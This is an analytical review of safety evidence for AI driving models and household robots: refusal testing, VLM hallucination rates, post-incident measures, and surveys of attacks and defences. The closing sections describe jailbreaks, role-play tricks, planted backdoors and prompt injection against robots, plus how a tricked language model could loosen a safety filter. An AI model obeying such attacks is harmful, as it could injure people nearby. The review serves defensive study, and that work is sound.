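Better evidence on refusal would be fairly easy to collect in simulation. Engineers could switch the flag off, give the model matched safe and dangerous instructions in the same scene, and count how often it refuses a safe instruction or accepts a dangerous one. If they tested 300 dangerous instructions in each of the nine situations (2,700 in all) and the model accepted none, they could claim an error rate below about 1% on dangerous instructions in each situation.

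Even then, the claim would apply only to the CARLA simulator. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one system and that RAISE may not carry over to other training data or to real streets. They also acknowledge that choosing hazards and interpreting evidence involves subjective judgement. Several co-authors reviewed the results to reduce that bias, but a regulator would expect an independent review.

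### Whether intent needs its own claim

The two patterns deal unevenly with the different ways an instruction can go wrong.

| Instruction | Place in the argument | Published evidence for SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, such as driving into a cone | Reject Instruction pattern | Training to refuse, but no rejection rate |
| Safe and clear, such as slowing down | Accept Adequate Instructions pattern | Part of the 73% average, for planned movements only |
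| Misleading, such as "turn right" where no lane leads right | Could fall under either pattern | One illustrated run, in which the car went straight on |
| Ambiguous, such as "turn left" far from a junction | Left to future work | One illustrated case, in which the car planned to move into the left lane |
| Adversarial, such as a jailbreak | Left to future work | None |

Unsafe instructions fit quite well into hazard analysis. Yu and colleagues judge an instruction by the driving situation, so engineers do not need to know the passenger's intent. For example, reversing is dangerous when a pedestrian is behind the car, regardless of who asks for it or why. Engineers can then treat a dangerous instruction as another source of hazard, and rejecting it as a function that can fail, much like obstacle detection.

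The misleading "turn right" instruction fits less neatly into a safety argument based on accepting or rejecting instructions. SimLingo drove straight on and stayed on the road, which was the safe outcome, but it neither followed the instruction nor clearly rejected it. A passenger who expected to turn might want to know that the car was not following the instruction. The argument also needs to cover cases where the car does something else without telling the passenger.

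Ambiguous instructions expose a larger gap. On a road with several lanes, far from any junction, SimLingo treated "turn left" as an instruction to change lanes in preparation for a turn. That reading is sensible, but the passenger may have wanted the driveway on the left, and if both manoeuvres are safe, a hazard analysis gives no basis for choosing between them. To show that the car carried out an "adequate" instruction, engineers would have to show that it did what the speaker meant. The safety case would need a claim such as "when an instruction has several safe readings, the car chooses one that the speaker would accept, or asks". Collision counts could not support that claim, so engineers would again need lists of the actions that people find acceptable.

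A claim about understanding passengers probably doesn't require a new form of argument. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates that cover claims about capability and address, among other problems, evaluation without ground truth. The claim about passengers could plausibly use such a template. The framework also includes normative arguments, which would suit the question of whose instruction counts when people in the front and back seats disagree. The SimLingo case includes neither a claim about understanding passengers nor evidence for one.

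### Testing what a VLM sees on the road

SimLingo's safety case includes the claim that the model processes camera information properly. This matters because a car can understand an instruction and still miss a cyclist who makes it dangerous to follow. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues show how an engineer might test such a claim before a model goes into a car. Following the survey of language model safety by Huang and colleagues, they separate design-time checks from run-time checks, and they call their design-time procedure qualification.

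They selected 1,000 daytime front-camera images of Boston from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Because other researchers had found errors in the labels of such datasets, two people relabelled the images by hand. Each labelled half and then checked the other's half, and they report perfect agreement. This may overstate how reliable the labels are, since it is easier to approve someone else's list than to produce the same one independently.

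Each model received the images with a fixed prompt. It had to list every car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle, pedestrian and traffic light, repeating an item for each one it saw. The rules told it to ignore everything off the road except traffic lights, so a child on the kerb who is about to run out doesn't count. A program then compared the model's list, $L$, with the human list, $G$, after merging synonyms:

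$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{|L\setminus G|+|G\setminus L|}{|G\cup L|}$$

The numerator is the number of objects the model falsely reported plus the number it missed. Suppose the road holds two cars and a pedestrian, and the model reports one car and a truck. It has made three errors by falsely reporting the truck and missing a car and the pedestrian. The combined list of real and reported objects has four items (two cars, a pedestrian and a truck), so the rate is 75%.

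The study tested two closed models from OpenAI and one open model, LLaVA.

| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a perfect list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Images with at least one error | 92.2% | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Average hallucination rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Overlooked objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

All three models missed far more objects than they hallucinated, and Mahawatta Dona and colleagues consider missed road users the more serious threat. The choice between the two OpenAI models is less clear than the average suggests, because GPT-4.5-preview missed 532 fewer objects than GPT-4o but hallucinated 98 more. In a car that brakes for whatever the model reports, GPT-4.5-preview would probably miss fewer people and cause more phantom braking.

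The measure gives equal weight to a distant parked car and a pedestrian directly ahead, so the totals do not show how many of the errors would matter to a driver. It also ignores position. If a model misses a cyclist on the left and reports a nonexistent one on the right, the errors cancel and the list is scored as perfect.

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues conclude that all three models hallucinated quite often and that neither design-time nor run-time checks are sufficient alone. They recommend their procedure as a "safety sandbox" for testing candidate models before deployment. The procedure has no pass mark, so it ranks models without showing that any of them meets a safety standard. Given these results, none of the three should be a car's only source of information about what is on the road. All three were released by early 2025, and newer models may do better.

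For the run-time check, LLaVA described each image five times and GPT-4o judged whether the first description agreed with the other four. Of the 62 descriptions GPT-4o approved, 57 were correct. But it also rejected 633 correct descriptions, about 92% of all the correct ones, so a car relying on the check would discard most of its usable information. The models took about six seconds per prompt, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. A more fundamental weakness is that checking for consistency cannot reveal an error repeated in all five descriptions, such as overlooking the same cyclist.

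The counts from this second test imply that 690 of LLaVA's 1,000 descriptions were free of hallucination, but only 78 of its lists were perfect in the design-time test. The run-time test must have used a looser definition of a correct answer, perhaps one that ignores overlooked objects. If so, the judge's 92% precision is little evidence of how well it catches the errors that Mahawatta Dona and colleagues consider most dangerous.

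The researchers acknowledge other limits. They excluded night and bad weather, and they settled on one prompt by trial and error without testing alternatives. They also don't know what data the models were trained on. The nuScenes images have been public for years, so the training data may have included some of them, in which case the models would do worse on new streets.

### Evidence about a model that somebody else trained

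Safety cases for machine learning usually cover how developers chose the training data, how they trained the model, and how it performs. AMLAS, an established method that Yu and colleagues cite, has separate stages for data and training. A carmaker that starts from a model someone else trained can test its performance but may have little evidence for those two stages.

SimLingo's developers can account for their own part of the work in detail. Renz and colleagues collected 3.1 million samples from a rule-based expert driver in CARLA, and they list the simulated towns they used, the situations they sampled more heavily and the training settings. But they started from InternVL2-1B, a model that other researchers had trained, which includes the language model Qwen2-0.5B. They adapted the language model with a method called LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds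 a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $r$ set the scale and size of the correction, and SimLingo uses $\alpha = 64$ and $r = 32$. Only the small matrices $A$ and $B$ change during training, so the finished driving model still contains the original Qwen2 weights, $W_0$, and whatever they encode from data that the driving team never chose. A record of the CARLA training describes $A$ and $B$ well but doesn't cover $W_0$.

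The gap is wider for the OpenAI models, because a carmaker cannot inspect the weights either. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues suggest that their results could help meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, which for high-risk systems include data governance, technical documentation, accuracy and monitoring after sale. These requirements apply to cars less directly than the paper implies, because the Act leaves most of them to be applied through vehicle type-approval law. The test results would also support only some of the requirements. A list of missed cyclists is evidence about accuracy, but not about where the training data came from or whether anyone checked them.

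Neither study shows that an externally trained model can satisfy requirements on its development history. SimLingo's safety case relies on a partial history, and the qualification study uses tests instead. A carmaker could ask the original developer for records and put them in the general-purpose module of a modular safety case. If the developer refuses or never kept them, the carmaker has to limit what the model can do so that the safety argument doesn't depend on its training.

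A carmaker could also train more of the system itself, and an earlier version of SimLingo suggests that this is feasible for the part that plans the path. SimLingo-BASE has no language abilities, and the small transformer that turns its image features into a path was trained from scratch. It completed 66.8% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, almost the same as the full model's 67.3%. The versions differ in other ways, but their similar results suggest that the pretrained language model contributed little to the driving itself. A carmaker could perhaps use such a model only to interpret passengers' requests, and not to steer.

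The image encoder, which converts camera pixels into features, is much harder to replace. With an externally pretrained encoder, SimLingo-BASE scored 6.87 on the official CARLA leaderboard, where long routes keep all scores low. When Renz and colleagues trained the same encoder from scratch with the same computing budget, the score fell to 0.45. They expect longer training would help but probably not close the gap.

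## The survey of physical risk control in robots

Kojima and colleagues, ten researchers at the University of Tokyo and one at the Japan AI Safety Institute, presented their survey at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. A safety case for a driving model argues that accidents will be rare, but their survey also covers what a robot should do after one.

Kojima and colleagues start from the premise that nobody can remove all physical risk from a robot once it leaves the fenced workplace and works among people. House rules such as "do not play near the robot" help, but someone may still walk into the robot's blind spot, or a motor may suddenly fail. Safety engineers would accept this, since "acceptably safe" has never meant harmless. Kojima and colleagues conclude that designers must also plan for what happens after an incident, because in a home "life still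 goes on".

The survey divides a robot's life into three phases: before deployment, after deployment but before an incident, and after an incident. Many of the measures it lists come from robots without foundation models, as techniques that future systems could adopt.

In a hypothetical test case, the household robot from earlier sections is carrying a full mug of hot tea to the grandmother's chair when the toddler runs across its path. The robot brakes hard, and the tea spills and scalds the child's arm.

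### Before deployment

The survey starts with hardware, such as series elastic actuators, which have a spring between the motor and the joint. The spring absorbs some of the shock if the arm hits someone. If a robot carrying tea hit a child, the spring would soften the blow but would not keep the tea from spilling. The survey also covers sensors that stop the arm on contact, but stopping the arm could itself cause a spill.

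Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe an experiment that shows the trade-off between stopping quickly and not spilling. A robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller did not account for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A controller that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. In a mug with a radius of 4 cm, those angles would raise the water at the edge by about 1.6 cm and 0.4 cm, so a mug filled to 1 cm below the rim would spill only in the faster stop. With steady braking from half a metre per second, the arm would travel 3.5 cm further in the slower stop.

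Data curation means collecting many varied demonstrations, so that fewer situations are new to the robot. One dataset in the survey, RH20T, has more than 110,000 episodes and records force, touch and sound as well as images. Kojima and colleagues do not list temperature among its signals. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) shows that this could matter, because bottles of water at 60 °C and 20 °C look identical to an ordinary camera but not to a thermal one. If a demonstrator slows down because a mug is hot, a robot with ordinary cameras sees the slower movement but not the reason for it.

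Developers can simulate a toddler stepping into the robot's path thousands of times, varying the friction of the floor, how full the mug is and when the child appears. This variation should help the model work in homes it wasn't trained on. Liquids are hard to simulate, though, because modeling them in detail takes a lot of computing.

In red teaming, researchers have added noise to camera images, changed the brightness, stuck printed patches on objects and put the word "Stop" into the scene. A mug with "STOP" printed on it might conceivably have the same effect by accident as the word researchers inserted.

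### Why a proof about a linear system does not cover a learned policy

Robust control offers something the other measures lack, a mathematical guarantee that holds even though engineers don't know the robot's physics exactly. In the standard version, they describe the system as

$$x^{(t+1)} = A\,x^{(t)} + B\,u^{(t)}$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the state at time $t$, such as positions and speeds, and $u^{(t)}$ is the command to the motors. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes without a command, and $B$ describes the effect of the command.

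An invented example with single numbers shows how the guarantee works. Let $x$ be the mug's distance from its planned path, and let the controller push back in proportion, so that $u=-kx$. Then

$$x^{(t+1)} = (a-bk)\,x^{(t)}$$

Suppose measurements show that $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the engineers choose $k=0.9$, the factor $a-bk$ always lies between −0.18 and 0.38, so the error shrinks by at least 62% at every step. This calculation covers every robot within those ranges without any trials.

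The calculation needs a short description of the state, limits on how wrong the model can be, and a controller simple enough to substitute into the equation. A VLA provides none of these. Its command depends on camera images and a sentence, so the state would have to include the furniture, the light and what the toddler is about to do. Nobody can set limits on the error by saying that a new kitchen lies within 10% of the kitchens in the training data. The controller is a network with perhaps billions of parameters, and a small change in the image can switch it to a different action, whereas in the example above a small change in $x$ can only cause a small change in $u$.

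Kojima and colleagues discuss robust reinforcement learning as an alternative. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and the robust version prepares it for unfavourable variations in its surroundings. It can handle nonlinear systems, but there is little theory for robots that must also obey constraints, such as avoiding obstacles. The survey cites an algorithm by Kitamura and co-workers for computing a robust controller that obeys constraints, for problems whose states fit in a table. Images have too many states for this, since even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has about $10^{30}$. Kojima and colleagues consider it largely an open question when and how such control could work for robots with foundation models.

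Engineers can still use this kind of mathematics on a smaller part of the robot. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) treat the liquid as a pendulum and calculate its length from the container's size and the liquid's depth. Their controller repeatedly computes the fastest stop that keeps the liquid below the rim. They report fast stops without spills on a real arm carrying water.

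The method assumes that the liquid is level with the mug when the emergency begins, which holds only if a slosh-free motion planner has been moving the mug until then. A VLA that carried the mug jerkily would break that assumption. The no-spill limit is also soft, so the controller can exceed it at a high penalty. The method would probably have prevented many spills like the toddler's, but a safety case would have to justify both the assumption and the soft limit. Control barrier functions and other safety filters, which a later section covers, also depend on a model of the physics.

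### Between deployment and the accident

Once the robot is in the home, Kojima and colleagues rely on runtime monitoring and measures against unfamiliar inputs. In Code-as-Monitor, one such monitoring system, a language model describes a constraint, such as keeping the mug upright, and a VLM writes a program that checks it in the camera images. Other researchers train a failure detector on records of when human supervisors stepped in, so it also learns from near misses.

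A warning must come early enough for the robot to stop gently. A toddler running towards a robot at 2 metres per second covers about 1.7 metres during a 0.87-second stop, so the robot must start braking when she is nearly two metres away. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests VLMs as monitors of household robots, therefore instructs them to give timely warnings of accidents such as spilled liquids.

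For unfamiliar inputs, one approach is to train for the worst case among several possible environments:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{P}\big[\ell_\theta\big]$$

The loss $\ell_\theta$ measures the errors of a model with parameters $\theta$, and the developer chooses the set $\mathcal U$ of environments $P$. If the only people in those environments are walking adults, the worst case in training will be milder than ordinary conditions around a toddler.

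Another approach, test-time adaptation, lets the model adjust some of its parameters to the data it receives after deployment. This may help the robot cope with a dim hallway, but after a month the family's robot will be running a slightly different model from the one the company shipped, and the evidence in the safety case covers only the shipped model. The survey does not discuss this problem.

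### After the spill

Suppose a robot has spilled a hot drink on a child. Kojima and colleagues suggest that a foundation model could detect what went wrong and plan new movements, with a remote human operator taking over if necessary. They also describe reset policies, which learn to return a robot to its starting state and reduce how often it enters irreversible states during training, although resetting the robot would not undo the child's burn.

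First aid is the most original part of the survey. Because specialised rescue robots will rarely be nearby, Kojima and colleagues want ordinary robots to check vital signs, call an ambulance, give useful information to people nearby or stop bleeding with bandages. The research they cite is about rescue robots, surgical robots and fire evacuation, not household robots. If a child's arm were scalded, the robot could call for help and tell an adult to hold the arm under cool running water, neither of which requires a robotic arm. Letting the robot treat the child is harder to justify, because a failure in its perception or control may have caused the scald.

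An accident in a fenced workplace also shows why stopping a machine may not be enough. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and stopping the machine then would not have removed the repellent from the air. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of how companies disclose AI incidents. The study found no mention of harm from AI in Amazon's annual reports before or after the accident, so other companies could not have learned from the accident by reading them.

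The last measure is learning from human intervention. A person watches the robot and stops it when failure looks imminent, and the developers treat the moments just before the stop as bad examples. In a simple version, they add a weight $w_t$ to the imitation loss from the first section:

$$-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t},\,l)$$

The method gives the moments before an intervention less weight than good behaviour, so the model learns less from those moments. This works best when the mistake comes shortly before the intervention. If the robot's mistake was filling the mug to the brim two minutes earlier, the method would penalise the braking but not the filling. It also requires someone to watch the robot, which in a private home would be either a family member or a stranger with access to the camera.

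### Malicious use and household authority

The survey covers unintentional physical damage. Kojima and colleagues mention other risks, including fraud and other malicious use, leaks of private information and environmental damage, but don't cover them. They define red teaming as imitating an enemy, but use it mainly to find out how robust a robot is. The boundary between unintentional and malicious harm is difficult to maintain, because the survey includes backdoors that make a robot misbehave when it sees an everyday object such as a yellow CD, and somebody has to plant a backdoor deliberately. The survey does exclude the case of the teenager who talks the robot into throwing knives.

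The survey gives little space to who decides what the robot should do. Suppose the grandmother asked for a full mug, but her son had told the robot never to carry hot drinks while the toddler was awake. Following his rule would have prevented the scald more reliably than most of the measures above. Kojima and colleagues call for better ways for robots to learn to follow social rules, and for legislation, insurance and ethical guidelines, but they don't consider whose instruction should take priority in a case like this.

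Tsai and colleagues address part of that question by proposing to give a VLA separate inputs for the task and the safety requirement, with a record of who set the requirement and an external check on who may change it. A guest could then ask for tea but could not lift the ban on hot drinks. They argue that putting the ban in a system prompt would not be enough because current VLAs do not give system prompts protected authority over other instructions. The proposal enforces a chain of authority once somebody has chosen it, but does not settle whether the son should outrank his mother. *RobotValues* (2026) tests robots on household decisions of this sort, where reasonable observers could disagree.

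Kojima and colleagues therefore mostly extend conventional robot safety and take up few alignment questions. Even as engineering, their survey is a catalogue of measures rather than a safety argument, because it sorts the measures by phase and leaves readers to work out which hazards each one addresses. For example, an engineer who started from the scald would see that the elastic actuator does not help with it.

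### The 2023 survey it builds on

Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues (2023) discussed safety in *Foundation Models in Robotics* mainly under two of the survey's eight challenges, uncertainty and safety evaluation. They wanted developers to test robots before deployment, whenever the model changed, and during operation. They also recommended monitors that predict failures and switch to a safer fallback.

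Their main example was KnowNo, a method that lets a robot ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous. A language model scores the possible actions, and the robot keeps a set $C(x)$ of plausible ones for the instruction and scene $x$. Engineers set the cut-off using examples from the intended environment, so that

$$P\big(\text{correct action}\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The robot carries out the action if the set has only one, and asks if there are more, as when "bring me my drink" could mean the tea or the juice. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the set may still lack the correct action for up to one instruction in 20, and the guarantee holds only for homes and instructions like those in the examples. The method still addresses misread instructions directly, while the later survey mostly approaches them through red teaming.

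Kojima and colleagues say that earlier surveys covered only parts of the first two phases. On the aftermath, this is fair to Firoozi and colleagues, who do not discuss injuries or first aid. But Firoozi and colleagues also call for new tests whenever the model changes. The three-phase scheme has no clear place for these tests, even though learning from interventions changes the model.

### What 2026 research has done about the three gaps

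Kojima and colleagues identify three areas that need more research: reducing risk before an incident, physical interaction with people (including what follows an incident), and weaknesses in the foundation models.

Newer tests have mainly shown how much remains to be done. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four robot models 97 simulated tasks, each of which the robot could complete safely or unsafely. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. The models completed the task in about 34% of attempts, and about 71% of those successes were unsafe. A general reminder to be safe made almost no difference. When the prompt described the specific hazard, the share of attempts that were both successful and safe fell from 9.8% to 5.9%. The models seem to have followed longer instructions poorly, so adding a specific warning to the prompt may not prevent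 accidents.

Work on physical contact has become more realistic. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot bathing a person whose body had soft tissue and movable joints. They calibrated the simulated body against pushes on a medical manikin. They set safety limits at 35% of the published forces at which people begin to feel pain, which gives 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen.

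The best system combined a language model with pre-programmed movements. It succeeded in 102 of 140 trials, but 79 remained after He and colleagues excluded those with too much force or contact in the wrong place. The VLA π0.5 succeeded once, and not safely, but the comparison is harsh on π0.5, which had no training for bathing. The simulated person also lies still unless the robot moves them, whereas a real patient may flinch or grab the robot's arm.

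The third gap remains wide. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a later review with the same main title as the 2023 survey, reports that these models usually cannot estimate the physical consequences of their mistakes. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) notes that safe contact still depends on compliant control or a protective filter below the language model. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to rely on guards.

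Research on how robots recover from failures has grown quickly, but most of it is about finishing the task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, built more than 2,000 failure scenarios with four levels of recovery: retrying an action, adapting it, restoring an object and restoring the surroundings. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), π0.5 recovered from about 31% of the failures where it had an opportunity to, while ACT, an older method, recovered from 2 of 31. *Recova* (2026) adds human demonstrations when the robot has no suitable recovery, so that it can handle more failures later.

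Resuming the task can be the wrong response when someone is hurt. The system in *ReCoVLA* (2026) starts a recovery only for types of failure included in its training, and otherwise lets the original model continue. A robot using this system to deliver tea might therefore continue the delivery after a child is scalded, if its training didn't cover that type of failure.

Benchmarks also tend to stop measuring at the point where first aid would begin. In *HospitalBench* (2026), a robot fails a task if it moves more than 5 millimetres towards a person while less than 30 centimetres away, and the run ends there. Luo and colleagues monitor the scene for five seconds after the robot completes its task, which is long enough to see a badly placed bottle fall but too short to see whether anyone helps.

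Tsai and colleagues come closer to addressing the household accident. They propose safe noncompletion, in which a robot may abandon its task but must first leave everything in a safe state. For example, a robot that receives a new request while holding a hot drink must put the drink down before doing anything else. This is a research agenda, and they do not present a working system. They say that when harm is unavoidable, the goal becomes limiting it and recovering, but they do not describe how a robot would care for the person it has hurt.

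## Surveys of attacks and defences for embodied agents

Kojima and colleagues' survey excludes malicious use, such as a teenager persuading a robot to throw knives. Three surveys from 2026 start with this kind of misuse. Li and colleagues at the National University of Singapore report that researchers have already induced language-controlled robots and a driving model to carry out harmful commands. The three surveys examine how developers could prevent this and whether anyone has shown that the proposed defences work.

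### Three ways to divide the field

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, January 2026), a survey from the University of Sydney, classifies threats to robots that use a language model for planning, and the defences against those threats. It excludes attacks on the vision system or the motors. The survey distinguishes three threats: jailbreaks, backdoors planted before the robot goes into use, and prompt injection, in which an attacker tampers with what the robot reads or senses in order to redirect its reasoning. It classifies each defence by its purpose (prevention, detection, mitigation, recovery or assurance), by the part of the robot it protects, and by its mechanism, of which it lists ten families.

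The Singapore survey, from April, covers vision-language-action models and classifies both attacks and defences by whether they take place during training or during operation. This division is useful to companies because different firms often control the two stages. A robot maker that downloads a finished model can do little about its original training but a lot about what happens when the robot runs.

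*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) is the broadest of the three surveys. The team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, reviewed more than 500 papers, including work on purely digital systems that is relevant to robots. They arrange the field in five nested layers: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and agentic systems. A door lock with face recognition has only perception, the innermost layer. A museum guide that holds conversations adds cognition, a self-driving car adds planning, and a humanoid adds physical interaction. The outermost layer, agentic systems, covers future robots with long-term memory, software tools and the ability to modify themselves. Each added capability gives an attacker a new target, and an error in an inner layer can spread outwards.

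All three surveys include RoboGuard, a system by Ravichandran and colleagues that checks a language model's plans against safety rules, but they classify it differently.

| Survey | Systems covered | Main division | Place of RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Sydney | Robots with a language-model planner | Threat and defence | Detection and mitigation, across planning, world model and execution |
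| Li and colleagues, Singapore | Vision-language-action models | Training time and operation | A slow check on decisions during operation |
| Li and colleagues, Fudan | Embodied agents of every kind | Layer of capability | Cognition, as a defence against jailbreaks |

Each placement is defensible, but an engineer who wanted to protect a planner and looked only at the planning layer of the Fudan survey would miss RoboGuard.

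### Why a chatbot's safeguards are not enough

Li and colleagues in Singapore give five reasons why the safety of VLAs differs from that of text models:

- Harm is physical and may be irreversible. A content filter can withdraw a bad answer but not a burn.
- Attackers can use camera images and the robot's readings of its own joints as well as words, so a filter on text sees only part of what reaches the model.
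- Safety checks take time, and a correct decision may arrive too late to matter.
- Errors build up over a long series of actions. If each of 200 steps independently carries a 0.1% chance of a serious error, about 18% of runs will contain at least one.
- Developers often fine-tune VLAs on demonstrations from many sources that nobody has vetted, which gives attackers a way into the training data.

Physical harm, deadlines and accumulating errors are old problems in robotics, so the list is partly a reminder to machine-learning researchers of what safety engineers already know. The wider range of inputs and the unvetted demonstrations are newer. The Singapore team goes too far in claiming that the data problem has no direct counterpart in text models, since the 2023 survey of language models by Huang, Ruan and colleagues already listed poisoned training data among the attacks. Poisoned data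 may be harder to spot in robot recordings than in text, which a reviewer can read, because a few altered arm movements among thousands of recordings look like clumsy demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues in Sydney add another difference, which is that whether a command is harmful depends on where the robot is. "Move forward" is safe on an open floor and catastrophic near a cliff. This is probably the most important difference for anyone writing a filter, because a list of forbidden commands cannot protect a robot.

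### Where the defences sit and what they assume

It is best to stop a backdoor before the model is installed in the robot. Huang and colleagues recommend tracing the model's origin, validating its training data and auditing it periodically. These checks work only if the robot maker can obtain the data or at least knows what to look for, which may not be the case with a downloaded model.

Li and colleagues at Fudan list 15 backdoor attacks on robot control but only one defence, which its developers tested on small networks competing in a simulator. They note that attacks now target vision-language-action models (VLAs), but defences do not cover them.

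Developers can also include attacks in a model's training, on the assumption that later attacks will be similar. In machines that combine several sensors, training against attacks on one sensor can leave the system less robust to attacks on another, according to work by Wang and co-workers cited in the Fudan survey. A company that had hardened its robot's camera would therefore have to retest the other sensors. The Fudan team lists more than 40 defences against adversarial attacks on robot control, but most are for control networks much smaller than VLAs, and only a handful protect VLAs themselves.

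Other training methods act on the model's behaviour. SafeVLA trains the model under limits on expected harm. VLA-Forget removes unwanted associations from a finished model once somebody has found them. Hi-ORS discards practice runs that earn a low task reward, so the model does not learn from them. But if the reward counts only cleared dishes, a robot that clears the table while swinging a knife past a toddler earns a high reward, and the run stays in the training data.

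Once the robot is running, the simplest defences are to put safety instructions ahead of the user's wishes in the prompt and to require plans in a fixed format, which ordinary software can check. However, a dangerous plan, such as throwing a knife, can also fit the format. The Sydney researchers accept that such measures do not stop jailbreaks that rely on role play, such as the teenager's story about the film.

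A robot can also keep a record of its commands and their outcomes, which helps it detect contradictions. Huang and colleagues report that a system combining such a record with protected prompts and safety checks raised task success by 30.8% under prompt injection. This figure measures only task completion, and a robot may complete more tasks under attack without causing less harm.

Some developers use one language model to judge another. In SAFER, for example, one model plans the task, another adds safety checks, and another scores the result. This approach depends on the models making different mistakes. The Sydney team points out that such systems rely heavily on models of the same family, which raises the common-mode problem that McDermid and colleagues described.

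RoboGuard and similar systems translate rules into formal logic. Li and colleagues in Singapore give the example "stay away from the laptop", which becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\lVert p_{\text{gripper}}-p_{\text{laptop}}\rVert > d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", $p$ is a position and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the minimum distance. Like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, a program that checks plans against this formula is unaffected by any cover story. The method assumes that the translation is right, that the robot knows where the laptop is, and that someone thought to include a rule about laptops. The Sydney survey reports that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 90% to under 2.5%. At 2.5%, one unsafe plan in 40 is still executed, so the robot needs further protection against someone who can keep trying.

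Fast filters, such as control barrier functions, operate closest to the motors and adjust a movement to keep the arm within geometric limits. They require someone to express the danger as a distance, a speed or a force.

### The cost of checking

The Singapore team describes current designs as two loops. In the slow loop, which runs about once a second, language models and VLMs interpret rules and look for hazards. In the fast loop, which runs about 100 times a second, simple calculations limit movement. A toddler running at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres between slow checks and 2 centimetres between fast ones. Only the fast loop can react quickly enough to prevent a collision, but it cannot recognise bleach in a drinking glass, as the slow loop can.

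Some newer monitors try to close the gap. RC-NF learns how the robot and its objects move in successful runs, and gives a warning in under a tenth of a second when a run departs from those movements. The robot can then return to an earlier state or make a new plan. The warning only shows that a movement is unusual, so a dangerous one, such as a practised throw of a knife, might not trigger it if the training runs included throwing.

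A filter's corrections can also make the VLA less reliable, because repeatedly redirecting the arm moves the robot into positions that were rare in the model's training data. Li and colleagues use this to explain why strict filters often reduce success on ordinary tasks. This also matters for a safety case, because engineers who test the model and the filter separately would not see the effect.

### Why the defences don't add up

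Huang and colleagues in Sydney conclude that the defences are fragmented, with each working within its own layer and passing little to the others. Logical rules apply to a symbolic plan, such as "pick up knife, go to sink, put down knife", but guarantee nothing about the arm's continuous movement. Control barrier functions do constrain that movement, but independently of the plan. In the kitchen, the rule checker could approve the trip to the sink, and the control barrier function could keep the arm a standard 20 centimetres (an invented figure) from the child, without either accounting for the wider gap a blade needs.

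The survey reports similar gaps elsewhere. Memory systems have no formal link to the safety rules, and simple runtime filters prevent local collisions but don't address a wrong intention. Developers mostly evaluate these systems in controlled simulations with fixed scores. The evidence for this diagnosis is narrow because the survey maps only six representative papers onto its scheme, but those papers support it.

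The Sydney researchers also conclude that no single defence can cover jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection. They match jailbreaks to checks on the model's reasoning and plans, backdoors to inspection before installation, and prompt injection to checks on incoming data.

Li and colleagues in Singapore sketch one remedy, in which the slow loop sets the limits that the fast loop enforces. A language model would detect the knife and set the filter to keep the robot a metre away from people. This would solve the problem in the example, but it also gives the language model some control over the filter that is meant to constrain it. If the teenager tricks the model into treating the knives as rubber, it may reduce the distance to 20 centimetres. Safety engineers would probably insist on a fixed minimum distance that the model can raise but never lower.

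For that reason, some of the separation the Sydney team criticises is worth keeping, but the layers need an agreed order of priority. The Singapore team lists conflicting interventions as an open problem. For example, a monitor may signal the arm to freeze while a filter is moving it away from a child.

### What the tests measure

Of the 17 benchmarks in the Singapore team's overview, 15 run only in simulation. The other two include physical robots, and both test jailbreaks. There is therefore more evidence from physical robots that attacks work than that defences do.

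Several common scores are also easy to misread. The safety violation rate is the share of runs with at least one unsafe action, so it rises with the length of the run. A robot with a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action at each step would score 18% in runs of 200 steps and 63% in runs of 1,000. The rate also ignores severity, so a brush against a cushion counts the same as a stab wound.

The performance drop rate compares success with and without an attack:

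$$\mathrm{PDR}=\frac{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{SR}_{\text{attacked}}}{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}}\times 100\%$$

A 50% relative drop in success rate can mean a fall from 90% to 45% or from 2% to 1%. Rates as low as 2% do occur in practice. In VLATest, which varies the lighting, the camera position and the objects in a scene, seven VLAs averaged 12.4% success on the easiest of four tasks and 0.5% on the hardest. Newer models may do better, but an attack can hardly lower the success rate of a robot that almost always fails. High scores can also mislead. Li and colleagues report that models often exceeded 90% on the widely used LIBERO benchmark because it tests them on nearly the same scenes they trained on.

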